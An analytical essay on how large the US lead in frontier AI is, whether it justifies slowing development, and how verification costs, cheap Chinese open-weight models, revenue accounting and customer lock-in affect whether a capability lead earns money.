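The size of the lead has become part of the argument over whether to slow AI development. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead over companies in authoritarian states, chiefly China, developers associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wanted to keep the lead as large as possible, to allow time for safety work.

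His argument can be written as a sum. If the leader is *G* units ahead, and the follower progresses at *f* units a month while the leader slows to *l*, the follower catches up after

*T* = *G* / (*f* − *l*)

If the leader is six units ahead and the follower advances one unit a month, the leader could stop completely for six months before the follower catches up, or advance at half the follower's pace for 12. If the hidden lead is really 18 units, as at the end of the worked example, the leader could stop for 18 months or advance at half the follower's pace for 36. Public lags could therefore badly understate how much the leader can slow down. They could also overstate it if the follower has unreleased models of its own or speeds up while the leader slows down.

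Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, replied in the newsletter ChinaTalk that nobody has defined how large a lead is enough. None of the people Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer, and their policies implied "the larger, the better". Public benchmarks have consistently put Chinese models months behind, but people who fear losing the race point to China's other strengths. Qian thinks most of these matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, for instance, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

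80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, as saying that the US is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". On that view, a six-month lead is a reason to hurry, whereas Amodei sees a similar lead as time that could be used for safety.

A lead does limit how long one side can safely slow down alone, as Amodei reasons, but Qian's objection shows that this reasoning can't lead to a decision until someone names a number. The reasoning also risks being circular, because one way to widen the lead is to let AI speed up American research, which a slowdown is supposed to restrain. Governments could avoid this by stating in advance what lead would be enough and how they would measure it. Measuring it would require inspectors with the kind of access METR had, at several companies, because the real lead can triple while the lag between released models stays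 at six months.

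## When a lead in capability brings customers and revenue

Customers also have to judge a lead, usually with far less access to the models than a government inspector would have. A company choosing between a leading model and a cheaper one must decide whether the lead is worth the extra price, using only the checks it can afford.

### What buyers can judge

A measurable skill is easy to sell because the seller can prove it. If an AI developer offers to translate a company's old software into a newer programming language, the company can use its existing tests to check the result. But a competitor with a cheaper model can then undercut the developer, because the company can run the same tests on the new model's work and switch if it passes.

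Legal advice is harder to compare. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for something whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. Car repair is a common example, because the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. A small business that uses AI to draft a contract is in a similar position. Most contracts never reach a court, so a serious flaw may never be noticed. A large law firm can judge the draft better, so the same work can be a credence good for one buyer and not for another.

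Buyers who can't judge quality rely on the seller's reputation, on guarantees, and on whether the seller accepts liability for mistakes. All of these can protect a leader whose models are no longer better than its rivals'. Its reputation comes from earlier models, and these buyers can't tell when its lead in quality has gone. A guarantee is useful only if the company can pay, which favours large, established sellers.

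### A cheap model against a leading one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading model fails at a task 2% of the time and a cheap one fails 5% of the time. If a free automatic test catches every failure, the software can simply try again until the test passes. A model with price *P* per attempt and failure rate *f* then has an average cost per correct result of

*P* / (1 − *f*)

If an expert who charges $100 an hour needs an hour to check each attempt, the average cost becomes

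(*P* + 100) / (1 − *f*)

| Leading model's price per attempt | With a free test, the cheap model wins below | With an expert's check, the cheap model wins below |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.97 | It loses even if it is free |
| $5 | $4.85 | $1.79 |
| $20 | $19.39 | $16.33 |

With the free test, the cheap model is the better buy if it costs just over 3% less than the leading model. With the expert, it has to be $3 to $4 cheaper at these prices, because every failure wastes an hour of checking. When the expert does the checking and the leading model costs less than about $3.16 per attempt, the leading model is the better buy even if the other one is free.

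Many buyers would skip the expert. If a failure then does $10,000 of damage, failures cost an average of $200 per task with the leading model and $500 with the cheap one. Buyers who don't know the failure rates can't make this comparison, but they don't need to if both sellers guarantee to pay for the damage. Each seller then has to add its expected losses to its price, so buyers only have to compare prices. This works only if buyers discover the failures. If they discover one in ten, the sellers expect to pay $20 and $50 per task, and the difference this makes to their prices shrinks from $300 to $30.

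Suppose the cheap model improves until it also fails only 2% of the time. Customers with a free test would notice almost immediately. A buyer who doesn't routinely check the work would need about 175 checked results from each model to be fairly confident that the cheap one wasn't still 3 points worse. Checking them would take 350 expert-hours, or $35,000. If the cheap model saves $1 per task, the buyer would have to run 35,000 tasks to recover the cost, so a small buyer would sensibly stay with the leader. An independent tester could spread that cost over thousands of buyers. A good public test of legal work could therefore shorten a leader's commercial advantage even if no developer trained on it.

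Long tasks make the contrast sharper. When a task has 50 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such tasks, and one that manages 95% finishes 8%. If the software can spot each mistake and allow two more tries at that step, both finish more than 99%. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls a task forgiving if there is a chance to notice and correct mistakes, and fragile if there isn't. It predicts that followers with cheaper models will do well on forgiving tasks, such as coding, while leaders can keep charging more for fragile ones, such as working out a dose of medicine.

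### Catalini, Hui and Wu's model

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They give each task *i* a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

*c*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) = *H*<sub>i</sub> / [*K*<sub>C</sub>(*A* + *K*<sub>IP</sub>)]

*c*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) = *w* · *t*<sub>fb</sub>(*i*) / *S*<sub>nm</sub>

In the first formula, *H*<sub>i</sub> is roughly how much someone has to measure to do the task, *K*<sub>C</sub> is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *K*<sub>IP</sub> is private knowledge. The cost to automate falls as computing power and knowledge grow. In the second, *w* is the expert's wage, *t*<sub>fb</sub> is the time until the real outcome is known, and *S*<sub>nm</sub> is the expert's experience. At a wage of $100 an hour and an experience level of 10, verification costs $1 if the outcome is known after six minutes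 and $10,000 if it is known after 1,000 hours.

A company automates a task when *c*<sub>A</sub> is below the human wage *w*. It can afford to verify the result when *c*<sub>H</sub> is below *B*, the most it is willing to pay for checking. These two conditions divide work into four regimes.

| Regime | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | Yes | Yes | Finding a figure in a long credit agreement |
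| Runaway risk zone | Yes | No | Drafting a contract whose flaws would appear only in a dispute years later |
| Human artisan zone | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit zone | No | No | Choosing which new company to invest in |

The last example, early-stage investing, shows how blurred the boundaries are. Catalini and colleagues describe it as work that resists automation because the outcome takes about a decade to appear. But they also warn that such work is "dangerously easy to fake", since AI can produce a persuasive investment memo today. A company that accepts the memo moves the task into the runaway risk zone.

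Under the model, the price of work in the safe industrial zone should fall towards the cost of the computing it uses, and profits should go to whoever can verify work cheaply, prove where it came from, or insure it. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article from MIT's business school, Catalini describes this as a shift from software as a service to "liability as a service". In one early case, the voice AI company ElevenLabs launched an insured voice agent in February 2026 after an insurance specialist certified it through simulated attacks. Catalini and colleagues advise most companies to rent general models and own the data and procedures for checking them. If these predictions hold, a lead in capability would not earn much for long unless it also made the work cheaper to insure.

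Catalini and colleagues assumed the model's parameters and have not fitted them to data. Some of the model's conclusions depend heavily on these assumptions. In a simplified version, doubling computing power doubles the share of tasks worth automating, until all tasks are. If hard tasks are no slower to verify than easy ones, the safe zone and the risk zone both double, and the verified share of automated work stays the same. That share shrinks only if hard tasks are also slower to verify or human expertise declines. The researchers expect expertise to decline because automation removes the junior work through which people become experts.

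The assumption that verification stays limited by human time is also debatable, because an AI judge can use one lawyer's rubric to check many answers, as in Drozdov and colleagues' legal test. Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI checker tends to share the blind spots of the AI it checks. That danger is real, but its size is another of their assumptions.

### Cheap Chinese models

In mid-2025, much lower prices did little to win customers for open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models easily. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, even though open models performed about 90% as well and cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US labs had only 23% of the traffic, though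 their total use was still growing. The five most-used models that month were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

At the 2025 prices, a task that uses a million tokens costs $1.63 less with an open model. In the worked example, that saving would easily justify switching if a free test could check the work, but not if an expert had to. Axios describes a similar pattern, in which companies use cheap models for routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service, and keep expensive ones for their hardest problems. But hard problems aren't always hard to check, so this doesn't show that companies choose models based on how easily the work can be checked.

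A share of tokens is also very different from a share of revenue. One investor told Axios that open models may eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, and Mozilla's technology chief said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. If open models handled 95% of queries at one-fiftieth of the price, and all queries were equally long, the other 5% would still bring in about 72% of the revenue.

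*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and concluded that leading developers can charge high prices for critical work. But the study compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better. If customers of a single model cared so little about price, its developer could charge 10% more, lose less than 1% of its use and collect about 9% more revenue, and would probably have done so already.

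Most companies known to have adopted Chinese models can quickly see whether a model works. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* notes that Airbnb reportedly chose Alibaba's Qwen over American models for customer service because it was cheaper and faster, and that Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, reportedly built on a model from Moonshot AI. Anysphere can tell within seconds whether a programmer accepts one of Cursor's suggestions.

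Even when a model's weights are open, buyers need to test the service they are paying for. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared companies that host the same six open models. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price didn't reliably predict quality. One host's copy was almost normal on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. With a good test, a buyer can find the cheapest host that passes. Buyers who can't test the hosts might conclude that the open model itself is poor and go back to the leader.

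Today's prices may not last either. The House Homeland Security Committee found that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which state funds and subsidised computing help them sustain. Some new licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A company can usually keep running a model it has already downloaded, so a price rise would mostly affect companies that want the next version.

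### What the revenue figures show

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicise annualised revenue, which scales up a short recent period to a full year. Both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. In March 2026, OpenAI's figure was about $25 billion and Anthropic's was $19 billion. OpenAI's had reached $50 billion by October, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) gives Anthropic's figure for November as $81 billion.

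OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners differently. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a partner, OpenAI counts its 20-cent share, while Anthropic counts the whole dollar, according to people interviewed for *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026). A company that sold $50 of tokens directly and $50 through a partner would report $100 by Anthropic's method and $60 by OpenAI's. Both methods follow US accounting rules.

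Mills reports that an earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. On that basis, Anthropic's revenue is about 16% higher than OpenAI's, instead of 62% higher. This comparison is still rough because the figures come from different months. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, 董's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that investors who tried to convert one company's numbers to the other's method decided they didn't have enough information.

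Annualised revenue is also much higher than what the companies take in over a year. 董 reports that Anthropic took in about $4.6 billion in 2025, though its annualised figure had passed $9 billion. Fast growth can produce such a gap without any exaggeration. If a company's revenue grows fivefold at a steady rate over a year, its annualised figure at the end is twice that year's revenue.

Anthropic's growth counts against a simple version of Catalini and colleagues' prediction, that prices for work a program can check will fall towards the cost of computing. SemiAnalysis attributes the company's rise to coding and agent work, much of which a program can check. Yet an analyst at PitchBook, a financial data firm, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at 44%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX's IPO Crown*, which means that work costing 56 cents to deliver sells for a dollar.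 Anthropic may have been able to charge this much because it kept releasing better models before rivals had matched the old ones.

However, the analyst thinks Anthropic needs a margin of about 70% to cover its long-term commitments to buy computing. At the same prices, its cost of delivery would have to fall from 56 cents per dollar of revenue to 30. Growth has also slowed. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 3.4-fold from March to July, when it passed $65 billion, but only about 1.25-fold from July to the figure published in November. Cheap competition may have contributed, since Kimi K3 came out in July, but a chip shortage or Anthropic's size could also explain the slowdown.

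A company can also lead in a skill that few people pay for. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was clearly ahead on FrontierMath, but OpenAI still appears to have had less revenue than Anthropic. Most companies have little use for research mathematics, even if it is easy to check.

### What customers pay for besides capability

Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from the products around its models. SemiAnalysis found that GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on its agent tests but didn't give users a better experience. It attributes this to Anthropic's harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work on files. Users may also have noticed qualities in Claude's work that the tests missed, such as the code quality that METR's maintainers noticed but automatic tests didn't measure. If so, part of Anthropic's apparent product advantage is a lead in capability.

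Usage figures alone combine the effects of the model, the brand and the product. A large customer could separate these effects by running a test with its own staff. It could put two models in the same harness, hide their names and record which results the staff prefer. Repeating the test with the names visible would show the effect of the brand, and letting each model use its own maker's harness would show the effect of the product.

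Safeguards and contract terms also affect which models companies buy. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic dropped a requirement to keep business customers' data for 30 days after "a lot of feedback", and replaced it with a system that gives companies more control over how their data is stored and reviewed. The change would have made the models easier for some companies to buy without making them more capable. In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, Catalini and colleagues expect a product that has passed the necessary audits to be very hard to replace. A follower with an equally good model would have to pass the same audits.

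A leader also needs enough chips to serve the customers it attracts. Anthropic has reportedly committed $80 billion to two computing suppliers. Open-weight models have an advantage here because many companies can host them. By August, one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

### Learning from customers or locking them in

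If a leader can train on its customers' corrections, its sales help to improve its model, which then attracts more customers. *The Task Frontier Race* describes two competing companies this way:

*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − *ρ*)*x*<sub>t</sub> + *χM*[2*σ*(*x*<sub>t</sub>) − 1]

Here *x* is how much more attractive the leader's product is, *ρ* is the fraction of that gap that the follower closes each period by ordinary means, and *M* is the size of the market. The leader's market share is *σ*(*x*), and *χ* is how much more attractive a product becomes for each unit of work it handles. Suppose *x* is 1, which gives the leader 73% of the market under the usual logistic formula, and the follower closes 20% of the gap each period. After one period, the gap shrinks to 0.94 if *χM* is 0.3 and grows to 1.08 if *χM* is 0.6.

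In this model, a lead can last because the leader learns from its customers or mainly because its market share protects it. *The Task Frontier Race* uses the term "pure lock-in" for cases where customer data makes the leader harder to displace but improves its abilities too little to justify the cost. The paper expects leaders to learn most where mistakes are visible and correctable, because records of those mistakes show what went wrong. Leaders would then have a lasting source of improvement in coding, which is also the kind of skill rivals can train most easily.

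Catalini and colleagues see more lasting value in data from work that is hard to check. They expect finished contracts and reports to lose value as general models learn to produce similar ones. They expect records of what experts rejected, and why, to keep their value because they help a company decide which AI work to trust. But these records are mostly held by banks, hospitals and law firms. Unless those customers share them, the advantage will go to them rather than to the developer of the leading model.

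Others think that customers stay mainly because switching is inconvenient. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* points out that chat histories and personal settings don't move easily between providers. Catalini and colleagues expect AI agents to make switching easier, since transferring data and testing a new system are themselves checkable tasks. Lock-in can also benefit followers. The House committee warns that replacing a Chinese model built into a company's products can take months.

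The rapid change on OpenRouter suggests that lock-in is weak where switching is easy, but it is weak evidence about companies that have built a model into their daily work. PitchBook's analyst described Anthropic's revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", so many of its customers may be free to leave. New customers are a better test of lock-in because they have no chat history to lose and no systems to rebuild. If the leader is still learning faster than its rivals, newcomers who try the competing models on their own work should choose the leader's as often as existing customers do. If existing customers stay while newcomers go elsewhere, lock-in is the more likely explanation.
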